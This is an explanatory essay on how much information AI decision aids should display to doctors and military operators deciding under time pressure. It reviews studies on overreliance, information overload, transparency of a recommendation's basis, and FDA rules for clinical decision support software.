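# How much information AI decision aids should show people under time pressure

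## What the choice is, and the terms it needs

A decision aid is software that gives a person information or advice for a decision that the person still makes. Doctors, drone operators and military staff may have to use one with only seconds or minutes to decide. An AI system can fill a page much faster than they can read it, so someone has to choose what goes on the screen, and researchers disagree about what to show.

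Take a doctor who leads a trauma team in a children's emergency department. The doctor stands at the foot of the bed while the ambulance crew, and then a colleague examining the child, call out what they know: how the injury happened, blood pressure, pulse, level of consciousness, a tender abdomen. The doctor has about a minute to decide whether to give blood. Mistakes run in both directions. Injured patients often receive transfusions they did not need, and others bleed to death before any blood reaches them, as Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, point out. An AI system with access to the same findings could put any of four screens in front of the doctor:

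- A recommendation, which names the option the system judges best: "Give blood now."
- A summary, which shortens the source material and does not say what to do: pulse high and rising, blood pressure low and falling, abdomen tender.
- The full record, with every reading and its time, the crew's report and the examination notes.
- A summary that opens into the record. This is detail on request: the doctor sees the short view first and can open more.

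Real displays mix these. Mastrianni and colleagues built two screens, one with a summary and the other with the same kind of summary plus a recommendation, and tested them on doctors. The doctors had as long as a spoken case report lasted, about a minute and a half on average, plus 30 seconds.

Before building anything, the researchers asked physicians at one hospital what they would want to see. Of the 19 who replied, 17 wanted the recommended treatment, 15 wanted the probability that the patient would need it, and 15 wanted the patient information the model had used. Only three wanted to know how well the model performed. The patient information and the performance figures are both part of the basis of the advice, which is the inputs, reasoning and known limits a person would need to check an AI output. Transparency is how much of the basis a decision aid displays. Most of these physicians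 wanted transparency about the inputs but not about the limits, though what 19 people expect to use is weak evidence of what would help them.

### Time limits, time pressure and stress

A time limit is a deadline for a decision, whether or not the person feels hurried. Time pressure is a time limit short enough that the person feels the need to work differently to meet it. A cue is one piece of information that bears on the decision, such as a blood pressure reading, and a decision strategy is the procedure a person uses to turn cues into a choice. For example, a doctor might weigh every cue or use only the most important one. People under time pressure often change their decision strategy.

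The same time limit can make one person feel rushed and not another. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) gave medical students and clinicians three, six or nine minutes to search the literature for the answer to a clinical question. Based on answer times in earlier research, they expected people to feel rushed on 84% of questions with the three-minute limit and 16% with the nine-minute limit. So they also asked after each question whether the time had been enough, and grouped the results by that reply instead of by the time limit. This gets closer to what people felt, but it can confuse time pressure with difficulty, because someone who finds a question hard is likely to report too little time and also to get it wrong, whatever the deadline. The way a screen displays the time also matters. In *Impact of a Search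 Engine on Clinical Decisions* (2019), the protocol for the same experiment, the team say they rejected a second-by-second countdown because it drew too much attention away from the task.

DeDonno and Demaree (2008), in *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, separated the feeling of time pressure from the deadline itself more cleanly. They had 163 students draw cards from four decks, two of which paid off over time and two of which lost money. They told all the students to choose within two seconds, but told half that this was usually enough time to learn the task and the other half that it usually was not. Over 100 draws, the students who expected enough time took on average about 22 more cards from the good decks than from the bad ones, compared with about 9 more for the students who expected too little.

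Stress is the bodily and mental response to demands or threats that a person doubts they can meet. Time pressure can cause it, as can a dying patient or a hostile audience. The stress that matters for a one-minute decision is the short, intense response to an ongoing emergency. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in ambulance work, distinguishes this from the chronic stress that builds up over a career.

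Some definitions of time pressure include stress. The one that van der Vegt and colleagues adopt counts a deadline as time pressure only if it induces stress. It seems better to define the two separately, because experimenters can produce one without the other. In *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (2025), Doroc, Yadav and Murawski stressed people with a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of unsmiling observers, then gave them puzzles with 40 seconds for each. Doroc (2026), in *Stressed and rushed?*, reports that stress had little effect on the quality of decisions unless people were also short of time, although the team had not planned that comparison.

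### Amount, kind and timing

The trauma doctor's four screens differ in more than one way, so people debating them can easily be arguing about different things without realizing it. A designer can vary how much the aid shows, what kind of output it gives, and when that output appears.

The amount of information, or information load, is the number of cues or the length of text that a person gets for one decision. The kind of information is whether the output is a recommendation, a summary or the source material. Amount and kind can vary separately. "Give blood now" and "pulse 150 and rising" are about equally short, but only the first tells the doctor what to do. A recommendation with a page of reasons has a higher information load than a five-line summary. If doctors do better with a bare recommendation than with a full record, that comparison alone can't show whether the advice or the brevity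 helped.

A label such as "medium risk" is a summary because it names no option, but readers may still look for advice in it. A physician whom Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed asked about such a label, "is it recommended, or is it not?"

Designers can change when an aid appears while keeping everything else fixed. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), lay people solved logic puzzles presented as prescribing medicine to sick aliens. Some saw a recommendation and an explanation before deciding. Others first decided alone, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could revise their decision.

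In an emergency, the designer has less freedom over when a recommendation appears, because the findings come in one by one. An early recommendation is based on little information and is more likely to be wrong, while one that waits for the full examination may come after the doctor has decided. In the trauma experiment, doctors had made about a third of their decisions before the recommendation appeared. Offering detail on request is also partly a choice about timing, because the doctor sees the rest of the record only after asking for it.

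### How much a person can read in a minute

Reading speed sets a rough limit on how much text an aid can usefully show in a given time. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most people between 175 and 300. At the average speed, a 600-word AI answer takes about two and a half minutes to read.

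That leaves the doctor no time to do anything about them. If *r* is the reading speed in words per minute, *T* the time limit in seconds, and *d* the seconds that the person needs for judgment and action, then the longest text the person can finish is

*W* = *r* × (*T* − *d*) ÷ 60.

Suppose the doctor needs 20 seconds to weigh the answer against what is happening to the patient and 10 seconds to give the order. Then *W* = 238 × 30 ÷ 60 = 119 words, about a fifth of the 600-word answer.

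| Reading speed (words per minute) | Time to read 600 words | Words in 60 seconds | Words in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 (slow end of the usual range) | 3 min 26 s | 175 | 88 |
| 238 (average) | 2 min 31 s | 238 | 119 |
| 300 (fast end of the usual range) | 2 min | 300 | 150 |
| 450 (skimming) | 1 min 20 s | 450 | 225 |

This calculation is only an illustration. The 30 seconds for judgment and action is invented, and people in a hurry skim. The skimming speed comes from the reading researcher Ronald Carver, who thought that readers shift between distinct speeds. Brysbaert finds no evidence for this beyond the difference between reading a text and scanning it for particular words, so the bottom row may overstate how much the doctor can read if she has to understand the text. A practised eye can also pick out one red number on a familiar display without reading in the ordinary sense.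 But older adults and people reading English as a second language are slower, and the trauma doctor is listening to a colleague at the same time. If a colleague reads the answer out instead, Brysbaert's average for reading aloud, 183 words per minute, allows about 92 words in the half minute.

Even the skimmer fails to get through 600 words in the minute. The arithmetic is silent on which hundred words the doctor should get.

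### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

Advice can be right or wrong, and the person can accept or reject it.

| | The person accepts the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Overreliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the pair to Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote about the misuse and disuse of automation in 1997. Both terms describe behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. A doctor can distrust a system and still follow its advice because nothing better is available.

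The table can count people as relying on advice that didn't affect their decision, a weakness that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) discusses in its review of 22 experiments. For example, a doctor who had already decided to give blood and then sees "Give blood now" lands in the top left cell. To get around this, most of the experiments in the review record a first decision, show the advice, and then let the person revise. Researchers can then look only at the cases where person and system disagreed. But in time-limited work, making a first decision uses up some of the little time the person has.

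Accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right, does not show how people reached those decisions. Suppose an aid is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions. A doctor who accepts every recommendation gets 80 right and follows all 20 of the aid's errors. A more sceptical doctor who rejects 15 of the good recommendations and 15 of the bad ones also gets 80 right, 65 by accepting the aid's answer and 15 by rejecting it. The two doctors make different mistakes, which matters if some mistakes do more harm than others. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that overreliance is usually worse for community health workers, because one who accepts a wrong answer may give the wrong dose, while one who rejects a correct answer falls back on training and supervisors. This doesn't carry over to the trauma bay, where a doctor who rejects a correct recommendation to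 give blood may have no time to fall back on anything.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how long people take to decide. Swaroop and colleagues note that most research on AI assistance looks at accuracy alone. In their second experiment, with 316 participants, people under time pressure who saw the advice before deciding were faster than those who saw it afterwards, but followed wrong advice more often. Mastrianni and colleagues, summarising that work, describe the accuracy of the two arrangements as similar, so anyone who recorded only accuracy would have concluded that the order hardly mattered.

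Explanations can also slow people down. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), different styles of AI explanation left overall accuracy unchanged, but people who got the most heavily persuasive version took much longer to answer, though times varied a lot from person to person. Timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared word by word on the screen, so the full delay was longer than the measured one.

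The value of saving time depends on the task. For someone working through a queue, 80% accuracy at 30 seconds a case gives 32 correct decisions in 20 minutes, while 90% accuracy at 40 seconds gives 27, so the faster, less accurate aid produces more correct decisions. A trauma doctor treating a bleeding child has only one patient, and the harm from ten extra seconds depends on how fast the child is bleeding.

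### The designs in dispute

An AI decision aid can use one of three designs. The simplest shows only a single recommendation or a short summary. A fuller design also shows the basis for the advice, so that the person can check the advice before acting. The third, detail on request, starts with a short view and lets the person open the rest.

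## The case for showing very little

One reason to choose the simplest design is that a longer text doesn't give people more time to read it. If the aid shows 300 words to a trauma doctor who has time to read about 119, the doctor will still read only about 119, and which ones will depend mostly on their position on the screen.

Even accurate, relevant cues can do harm if they take up the time a doctor needs to reach a more important one. Suppose a doctor takes three seconds to absorb each cue and has 30 seconds, enough for ten, and that one cue, a falling blood pressure, matters far more than the others. If the screen shows ten cues, the doctor will reach it. If the screen shows 40 in no particular order, the chance of reaching it drops to 25%.

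The numbers are hypothetical, and the result depends on the cues being in no particular order. If the screen lists them by importance, the doctor sees the blood pressure first and can ignore everything after the tenth line, so this is partly an argument for good sorting. But people jump around a list, reread lines, and spend seconds deciding whether the next one is worth reading, rather than reading straight down until time runs out. And a system that can sort the cues reliably could show only the top few.

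### The inverted U

Researchers usually describe information overload with an upside-down U curve, in which decision quality rises with information load up to a point and then falls. Schroder and colleagues proposed this shape in 1967, and later writers often cite a 2004 review by Eppler and Mengis.

On the left of the curve, people lack facts they need, so another cue is likely to improve the decision. Near the top, new cues mostly repeat what people already know. Past the top, people have more than they can process. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) write in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* that people then get confused, lose track of priorities and find it harder to recall what they read earlier. If that is right, surplus information makes people worse at using even the information they have read.

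There is some evidence that people perform worse when given more information, but it is patchy. Chewning and Harrell (1990) had people predict whether a firm was heading for financial distress from four, six or eight cues. About a third showed signs of overload: they no longer used every cue, and their decisions became less consistent. The rest apparently coped. In some other experiments, performance rose and then fell as people got more information, while in others it fell from the start. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002) found that people who got more relevant information about cities were no better at ranking them by size.

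A single extra cue can also make predictions worse. In Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), people predicted the results of professional basketball games less accurately when they were told the names of the teams. The names added too little information to overload anyone, so the problem was presumably the kind of information rather than the amount, with familiar names drawing attention away from better evidence.

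The curve is also hard to refute, because the peak can be anywhere, depending on the task, the person and the screen layout. A researcher who finds that more information helped can say the experiment was to the left of the peak, and one who finds that it hurt can say it was to the right. Even if the curve is correct, a designer can't use it to decide whether a trauma doctor should get three cues or thirty. The experiments support fairly well the weaker claim that additional relevant information often fails to improve decisions, but they show outright harm less consistently.

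### One alert for the officer in the field

Some military writers want armies to adopt this approach. In *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (2025), Matei, a professor of communication at Purdue University, and Reed, an Army intelligence warrant officer, start from mission command, the US Army's practice of telling junior commanders what to achieve and letting them decide how. They argue that these commanders should send a lot of data up and get very little back. In their words, "Tactical teams see only the information that enables rapid initiative within intent", while headquarters can look at everything.

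One article proposes that AI filter information for commanders in two steps. The AI first turns video, reports and sensor readings into a structured database, then picks out what a particular commander needs. To guide the selection, commanders and their staff write down in advance the few questions that matter most to the mission (three to five in one system the article describes). A battalion commander who would otherwise get 40 updates about collapsed bridges might instead get one line saying that the main supply route is compromised and recommending another.

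Besides limited attention, the article gives unreliable radio links as a reason for brevity. Links at the front are slow, and the enemy tries to jam them, so a short message may be the only one that gets through.

Matei and Reed's paper offers limited evidence for its argument. It opens with a fictional Ukrainian intelligence captain who gets a single alert about a halted armored column and requests a strike without opening the underlying feeds. Matei and Reed never say whether the AI identified the column correctly. They also cite Eppler and Mengis for the curve, and a student simulation at West Point in which AI decision aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing on it from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. That is a large gain in speed, but it doesn't show whether people chose the right targets or whether the aids helped because they showed less.

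### Hunting targets with one, five or nine reports

The US Army Research Laboratory and several partners tested the effect of extra information more directly, in two experiments published in 2016. They built a computer game in which players hunt for hidden targets on a 14-by-14 map grid. A new target appears every 15 seconds and does not move. The player reads short text reports about its location and sends one of four units to capture it. Half the reports give the right square, and the rest are off by one square up, down, left or right.

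In the first experiment, 24 civilian employees of the laboratory each played three rounds, with one, five or nine reports per target. All the reports on a target arrived within 16 seconds, and they stayed on the screen, so nobody had to memorize them.

Combining reports can help a lot in this game. Suppose a report places a target at C7. The target has a 50% chance of being there and, if errors are equally likely in every direction, a 12.5% chance of being at each of the neighboring squares B7, D7, C6 and C8. A second report then places the same target at C9, which means it could be at C9, B9, D9, C8 or C10. Only C8 fits both reports, so the target must be there, even though both reports were wrong. If the second report had repeated C7 instead, the probability of C7 would have risen from 50% to 80%.

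People got no measurable benefit from the extra reports. They took 19.05 seconds on average to capture a target with one report, 21.10 seconds with five and 21.14 seconds with nine. These differences are well within what chance would produce (*p* = .62), so the experiment doesn't show that extra reports slowed anyone down. With 24 people, it could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

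The researchers then fed the same reports, with the same timing, to a program that combined them perfectly. It sent a unit to the square in the first report and redirected it as more reports came in. The program was much faster with five reports than with one, but the gain from five to nine was smaller. The reports therefore contained useful information that people failed to extract.

One possible explanation is that extracting the information wasn't worth the trouble. Units moved one square every three seconds, so a player who acted on the first report and then tried the squares next to it lost only a few seconds per wrong guess. The researchers treat the program's improvement as evidence against this explanation, but they report it in standardized scores, which makes it hard to tell how many seconds were at stake.

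The second experiment used 28 pairs of university volunteers and split the job between the two players. One, the intelligence officer, read the reports and marked likely targets on a shared map, and the other, the operations officer, moved the units. In some pairs each player saw only the information for their own role, and in the others both saw everything. Much like Matei and Reed's field commander, an operations officer in the first group saw marks on a map but none of the reports behind them.

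Pairs who shared everything were not significantly faster or slower than the other pairs. They rated their situation awareness (their grasp of what was going on) lower, at 3.04 against 3.32 on a four-point scale, and they trusted their partners less, at 3.42 against 3.76. Advocates of short displays can cite the speed result, because keeping the reports from the operations officers caused no detectable delay.

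The ratings are harder to interpret. Someone who can see a partner's evidence can also see the partner's mistakes, so the lower trust may have been better justified. The researchers point out that the awareness ratings may reflect confidence more than awareness. Some operations officers who could see the reports seem to have started doing their partner's job as well. They sometimes moved a unit well before the partner had marked a target and sometimes long after, and the rounds in which this timing varied most were also the slow ones.

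### More output from AI systems

The game involved no AI, and its reports were a few words long. Three more recent experiments varied how much people had to deal with when they used AI systems, each in a different sense.

Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at judging which answers were right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 179 people answers from language models and asked how likely each was to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, some with a short one of 24 to 34 words, and some with only a phrase of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People's confidence rose with each increase in length.

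The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a person rated a right answer higher than a wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version, which is no real difference. The models' own internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 in the same research, so the models contained useful information about their own reliability that the explanations did not convey.

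People did respond to the opening phrase, giving much lower ratings to answers that began "I am not sure" than to those that began "I am sure". When the researchers selected the cases where this wording matched the model's internal probability, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which a hundred other words had not helped them do. Their own final answers still did not become more accurate. The models are old now (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o), and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions, but readers may still take length as a sign of quality. Chervany and Dickson saw something similar in 1974, when people with more raw production data made costlier decisions and were more confident in them.

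Having more AI advisers helped up to a point. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 260 people predict someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want a second meeting. Each person made 50 predictions, first alone and then with advice from one, three or five AIs, each right on exactly 70% of the cases. On income, people were right 73.7% of the time with three AIs and 70.6% with one. On dating, median accuracy rose from 64% to 68%. Three AIs made no significant difference on reoffending, and five did not significantly beat one on any task.

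If the AIs' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 78% of the time with three AIs and 84% with five. These AIs had learned from the same data, so their errors overlapped and the true gain was smaller. People still seem to have missed some of that gain, particularly when the AIs disagreed. With five AIs, advice improved accuracy when the split was four to one, but not when it was three to two. Accuracy seems to have risen and then fallen as the number of AIs increased, though the experiment doesn't establish that five AIs were worse than three. The smallest amount of advice was not the best, which counts against the most extreme version of the case for brevity.

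The steepest fall in accuracy comes from an experiment on factory managers. Figliè and colleagues gave 134 of them a year of simulated machine data, either through a dashboard of charts or through a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The managers needed three cues for the first task, which was to find the day in May when the factory used the most energy. They needed four for the second, which was to work out which cutting machine would benefit most from an automatic power-down, and 16 for the third, which was to assign three repair crews to three machines from different families. On a scale where 1 is a perfect answer, accuracy fell from 0.894 on the first task to 0.846 on the second and 0.488 on the third.

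This looks like the right-hand side of the curve, but there are other explanations. The third task had five steps where the first had one, and everyone did the tasks in the same order, so people may also have been tired by the end. The first question has one correct answer, while the score on the third depends on how the researchers weighed downtime, energy use and scrap, so a manager with other priorities would lose points. Most importantly, the same data was available throughout, and the experiment varied how many cues the managers needed. Hiding 12 of the 16 cues would have made the third task impossible.

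The chatbot answered the question without showing everything else. On the first task, a simple lookup, chatbot users were faster than dashboard users (81 seconds against 118) and somewhat more accurate. On the third task, which required comparing many machines, they took 380 seconds against 339, with accuracy of 0.470 against 0.502, and both differences could be chance. Under the overload argument, the narrower view should have helped most on this task, but it showed no benefit. The researchers suspect that chatbot users had to remember earlier answers, while the dashboard kept the figures in view.

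None of this work put people under the kind of deadline that the trauma doctor faces:

| Experiment | What increased | Time limit | Time people took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army target hunt, first experiment | Reports per target, from 1 to 9 | None per decision, but a new target every 15 seconds | About 20 seconds per target |
| Figliè and colleagues | Cues needed, from 3 to 16 | 3, 6 and 10 minutes, with no countdown on screen | About 1 min 40 s, 3 min 14 s and 6 min |
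| Tsuchiya and Baba | AI advisers, from 1 to 5 | None reported | About a minute per prediction |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Length of explanation, from about 9 words to as many as 115 | None reported | About a minute or less per question |

The last two times are estimates based on session length and rate of pay. Only the factory experiment had a real time limit. Its designers wanted to avoid time pressure, so they hid the clock and set the limit well above the time people had needed in a trial run. Information that didn't help people at their own pace seems unlikely to help them in a hurry. It is harder to guess how much it would harm them, if at all, since hurried people may skip the extra information.

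### Something has to combine the evidence

People in the target hunt couldn't use the extra reports, which supports the case for showing very little, but the perfect program's results show that the reports contained useful information. A designer could delete eight of the nine reports and show "C7", which is right half the time. Or the designer could run all nine through the program and show "C8", which draws on every report. Both screens are equally brief, but only the second improves on what people already had. Nobody in the experiment used the second screen, so its actual value to a person is unknown.

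The program was perfect because it relied on the rules of the game, in particular the rule that a report is never off by more than one square. Suppose a real sensor is sometimes off by two. The target is at C7, and one report gives C7 while another gives C9. The program will report C8 as certain. A player shown only "C8" will find an empty square and have no other lead, whereas a player shown both reports would try C7 and C9 next.

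Part of the second Army experiment shows how much bad guidance can slow people down. The reports came from two sources, one right 90% of the time and the other 10%. Depending on the round, the sources were labeled correctly, unlabeled, or labeled the wrong way round. Players took 11.20 seconds per target with correct labels, 13.24 with none and 16.97 with swapped ones. Compared with no labels, the gain from correct labels was too small to rule out chance, but the loss from swapped labels, nearly four seconds per target or 28%, was large enough to do so. This happened even though the intelligence officers could see every report and could have noticed that the "reliable" source was usually wrong. A system that condenses reports also has to determine which source is reliable, and someone who sees only its output is much less likely to catch a mistake.

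When people can't check a system, their decisions tend to be about as good as its output. In the multiple-choice part of the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people who mostly lacked the relevant knowledge picked the model's answer 82% of the time. They answered 51% of questions correctly with a model that scored 52%, and 45% with one that scored 47%. A trauma doctor knows far more about the task than they did, but a doctor with one line on the screen and no time to look further may also be unable to check the system.

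That suggests a rough test for the design. Suppose a doctor who works from the full record for one minute makes the right decision in 75% of cases. A one-line output that is right in 85% of cases would be an improvement even if the doctor followed it blindly, and one that is right in 70% would do harm unless the doctor caught enough of its errors. This comparison assumes that all mistakes are equally bad, but a designer who wants to show very little still needs both accuracy rates, measured on the same kind of patients and under the same time limit. For a calculation with known rules, like the one on the grid, the system will often be more accurate than the doctor. This is less clear for a language model that condenses free text, because the result depends on how its summaries compare with the source material.

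Matei and Reed have a partial answer to the problem of dependence. Headquarters keeps the full data in their scheme, and staff review the alerts and adjust the thresholds in the system they use as an example. But that check happens away from the person who acts, and possibly after the strike. It also covers only what the system was looking for, so an event that none of the commander's three to five questions anticipated may never reach the screen. A hospital has no headquarters, but a doctor may still notice a cue missing from the display by seeing the child or hearing a colleague call out the findings. An officer who knows the battlefield only through the display has no other source of information.

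## The case for showing the basis of the advice

Seeing the basis of a recommendation can help the trauma doctor catch the system's mistakes. Suppose the aid recommends giving blood because it recorded a blood pressure of 60, but the reading is that low because the cuff slipped. If the aid shows the reading next to the recommendation, a doctor who can feel a strong pulse at the child's wrist may need only a second or two to suspect it. If she sees only the recommendation, she knows that the child looks better than the advice implies, but she can't tell whether the system has made a mistake or detected something she missed.

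### What a person in charge adds

Hospitals and armies that leave the final decision to a person usually expect that person to catch the system's mistakes. For a yes-or-no decision, it is easy to work out when this helps. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the advice is right, *c* the share of wrong advice that the person rejects, and *u* the share of right advice that the person rejects. Compared with following the aid blindly, the person changes accuracy by

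*c* × (1 − *p*) − *u* × *p*.

For a person who accepts everything, *c* and *u* are both zero, so accuracy doesn't change. The person adds only a delay and someone to hold responsible. Occasionally rejecting advice on a hunch is worse, because most of the advice is right. If the aid is right 80% of the time, a doctor who rejects half of its wrong recommendations and 5% of its right ones raises accuracy by six percentage points. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, the same doctor lowers accuracy by about two points. People therefore have to check more selectively as systems improve, and a recommendation without its basis gives them little information for doing so.

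A separate reason to show the basis of the advice is that the person who acts on it is responsible for the decision. A doctor who withholds blood from a child who then dies has to explain the decision to the parents, the hospital and perhaps a court. "The system advised against it" is a poor explanation, because her job was to judge whether the advice was right. She can give a better one only if she knew at the time which findings the advice was based on.

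In the military, the argument applies to people who order attacks, because the laws of war require them to do what is feasible to verify that a target is a military one. An alert that reads "armored column halted at the crossroads" gives an officer nothing to verify. If the alert also shows that it rests on a single drone image taken 40 minutes ago, the officer can ask for a newer one. The captain in Matei and Reed's story requests a strike without opening the feeds, and would have been accountable for the strike if the column had been buses.

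But responsibility can also be a reason not to use the fuller display. If a page of evidence is on the screen for 30 seconds before a doctor has to act, investigators can later find the crucial reading on line 23 and ask why she missed it. Showing evidence that nobody has time to read may therefore protect the manufacturer more than the patient.

Some evidence suggests that AI advice makes people feel less responsible for their decisions. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone pilots who decide whether to attack. They had 15 seconds or 4 seconds for each decision, with or without an AI recommendation, and afterwards rated how responsible they felt from −100 to 100. The average rating was 69 with AI advice and 75 without it.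 It was 71 with the 4-second limit and 73 with the 15-second limit.

These are small drops on a 200-point scale. The researchers had expected hurried people to rely on the AI more and decide differently as a result, but the only difference they report in attack rates is between types of mission. The experiment gives some support to the worry about responsibility, but it doesn't test whether showing the basis helps, because the researchers never varied how much of it people saw.

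### The US rule for medical software

US law contains a version of this argument. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as one. In 2016 Congress exempted some of this software in the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from January, explains how the agency reads the exemption. Software has to meet all four of these criteria:

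1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis of the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

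FDA recommends that developers meet Criterion 4 by stating what the software is for and who should use it, identifying its inputs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The output should also show what is unknown about the particular patient, including missing or corrupted readings. For example, software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease can meet Criterion 4 if it shows how the patient's data match the criteria in the guidelines and which expected inputs were missing.

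In another of FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after an annual mammogram. Its developers disclose quite a lot, including that they trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the doctor has plenty of time. But FDA would still regulate the software as a device because the doctor can't see what information it took from the record, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables drove the recommendation.

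FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails Criterion 4 no matter how much it discloses, because a clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis of the recommendation". The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias, which includes both relying too much on the software and failing to act because no alert appeared.

Some of FDA's examples come in pairs that differ mainly in how urgent the situation is:

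| FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does the same for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment |
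| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

The cardiovascular pair is the clearest example because both versions use the same inputs and differ only in the time period. FDA lists these pairs in its discussion of Criterion 3 and doesn't explain why the 24-hour version is different, but the natural explanation is the time available for review. A doctor can look into a long-term risk over several appointments, but if the patient may have a heart attack tonight, the doctor has to decide right away whether to act on the prediction.

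Software that fails the test is a medical device, so its maker has to meet FDA's requirements for devices, which can include getting clearance or approval before selling it. Once the maker has met them, hospitals can use the software in emergencies. FDA's list of devices includes alarms for sepsis and stroke, and an aid that tells a trauma doctor to give blood would presumably belong there too. If that aid read the child's pulse continuously from a monitor, it would also fail Criterion 1. The logic seems to be that if the doctor can't check the software at the bedside, the regulator should check it beforehand.

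The rule therefore only partly supports the case for showing the trauma doctor the basis of the advice. Congress accepted that a clinician who can review the basis provides some protection. But as FDA reads Criterion 4, a trauma aid cannot meet it by showing more material, because the doctor lacks the time to review it. FDA also tells developers to avoid information overload by putting the most decision-relevant information first and making more detail available as appropriate.

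According to the law firm Covington, FDA's 2022 guidance also excluded time-critical software, but under Criterion 3, and critics objected because the statute does not mention time. The 2026 version moves the exclusion to Criterion 4, where it is easier to defend because reviewing something takes time. FDA will also no longer enforce the device rules for software that gives one recommendation instead of a list, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The new guidance puts more emphasis on usability, including the warning about overload.

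The FDA still has not defined "time-critical". Its examples go well beyond decisions that take a minute and include software that uses daily readings to predict whether a heart failure patient will need to go to hospital. Developers therefore have to guess whether software that supports a decision due by the next morning is time-critical.

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Cooley, questions FDA's evidence on automation bias. Doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 article from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. That is weak support for a rule that covers so much software. But psychologists have since tested more directly what people do with fallible advice when they can see its basis.

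### Choosing a drone with fallible advice

Much of this work comes from the University of Western Australia, where students choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each simulated mission. The vehicles may fly, drive or float. The better choice depends on how soon each would arrive, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would use, and the importance of each factor varies by mission. Rain, traffic and other conditions along the route can change how the vehicles score on these factors. A program called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A, and the student accepts it or picks the other, Plan B.

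In most of the experiments, students used two versions of the display. Low transparency showed only the importance the Recommender assigned to each factor, with larger table rows for more important factors. High transparency also showed which vehicle it rated better on each factor, along with three bar charts of the scores it calculated and the conditions it took into account.

The charts should make mistakes easier to find. Suppose arrival time carries 80% of the weight. An aerial drone would take 20 minutes and a ground vehicle 24, but rain on the drone's route adds eight minutes, so the ground vehicle is the better choice. The Recommender doesn't account for the rain and proposes the drone. A student with the low-transparency display has to work out both arrival times to find the mistake, while a student with the high-transparency display can see that the rain symbol on the map is missing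 from the chart.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students completed 100 missions with each display, with up to 25 seconds per mission. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. With high transparency, students accepted right advice more often, by 0.57 to 0.70 standard deviations depending on the group, and made correct decisions faster. They did not reject wrong advice more often. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong, a measure that combines the two rates, rose modestly, by 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations.

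About half the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60%. Showing the confidence level made no overall difference. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, students rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice, and they took longer to decide.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students up to 60 seconds to choose a vehicle for each mission. One group saw no charts, another saw charts of the final scores, and a third also saw how the system had calculated those scores. When the students were also given recommendations, which were right on 82.5% of missions, those who saw charts chose the right vehicle 91% of the time. This was about half a standard deviation better than students who got only the recommendation, and well above the 82.5%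 they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. By the formula above, they must have rejected nearly half of the wrong recommendations, so people can protect against the system's errors when they have time to check.

The charts took time to read, but showing more didn't always take longer. Averaged over missions with and without recommendations, correct decisions took 14.2 seconds without charts, 19.9 seconds with the final scores, and 15.7 seconds with the full calculation. The researchers attributed the shorter time with the full calculation to its simple symbols. This suggests that designers can't judge how much time a display will add just by counting what is on it.

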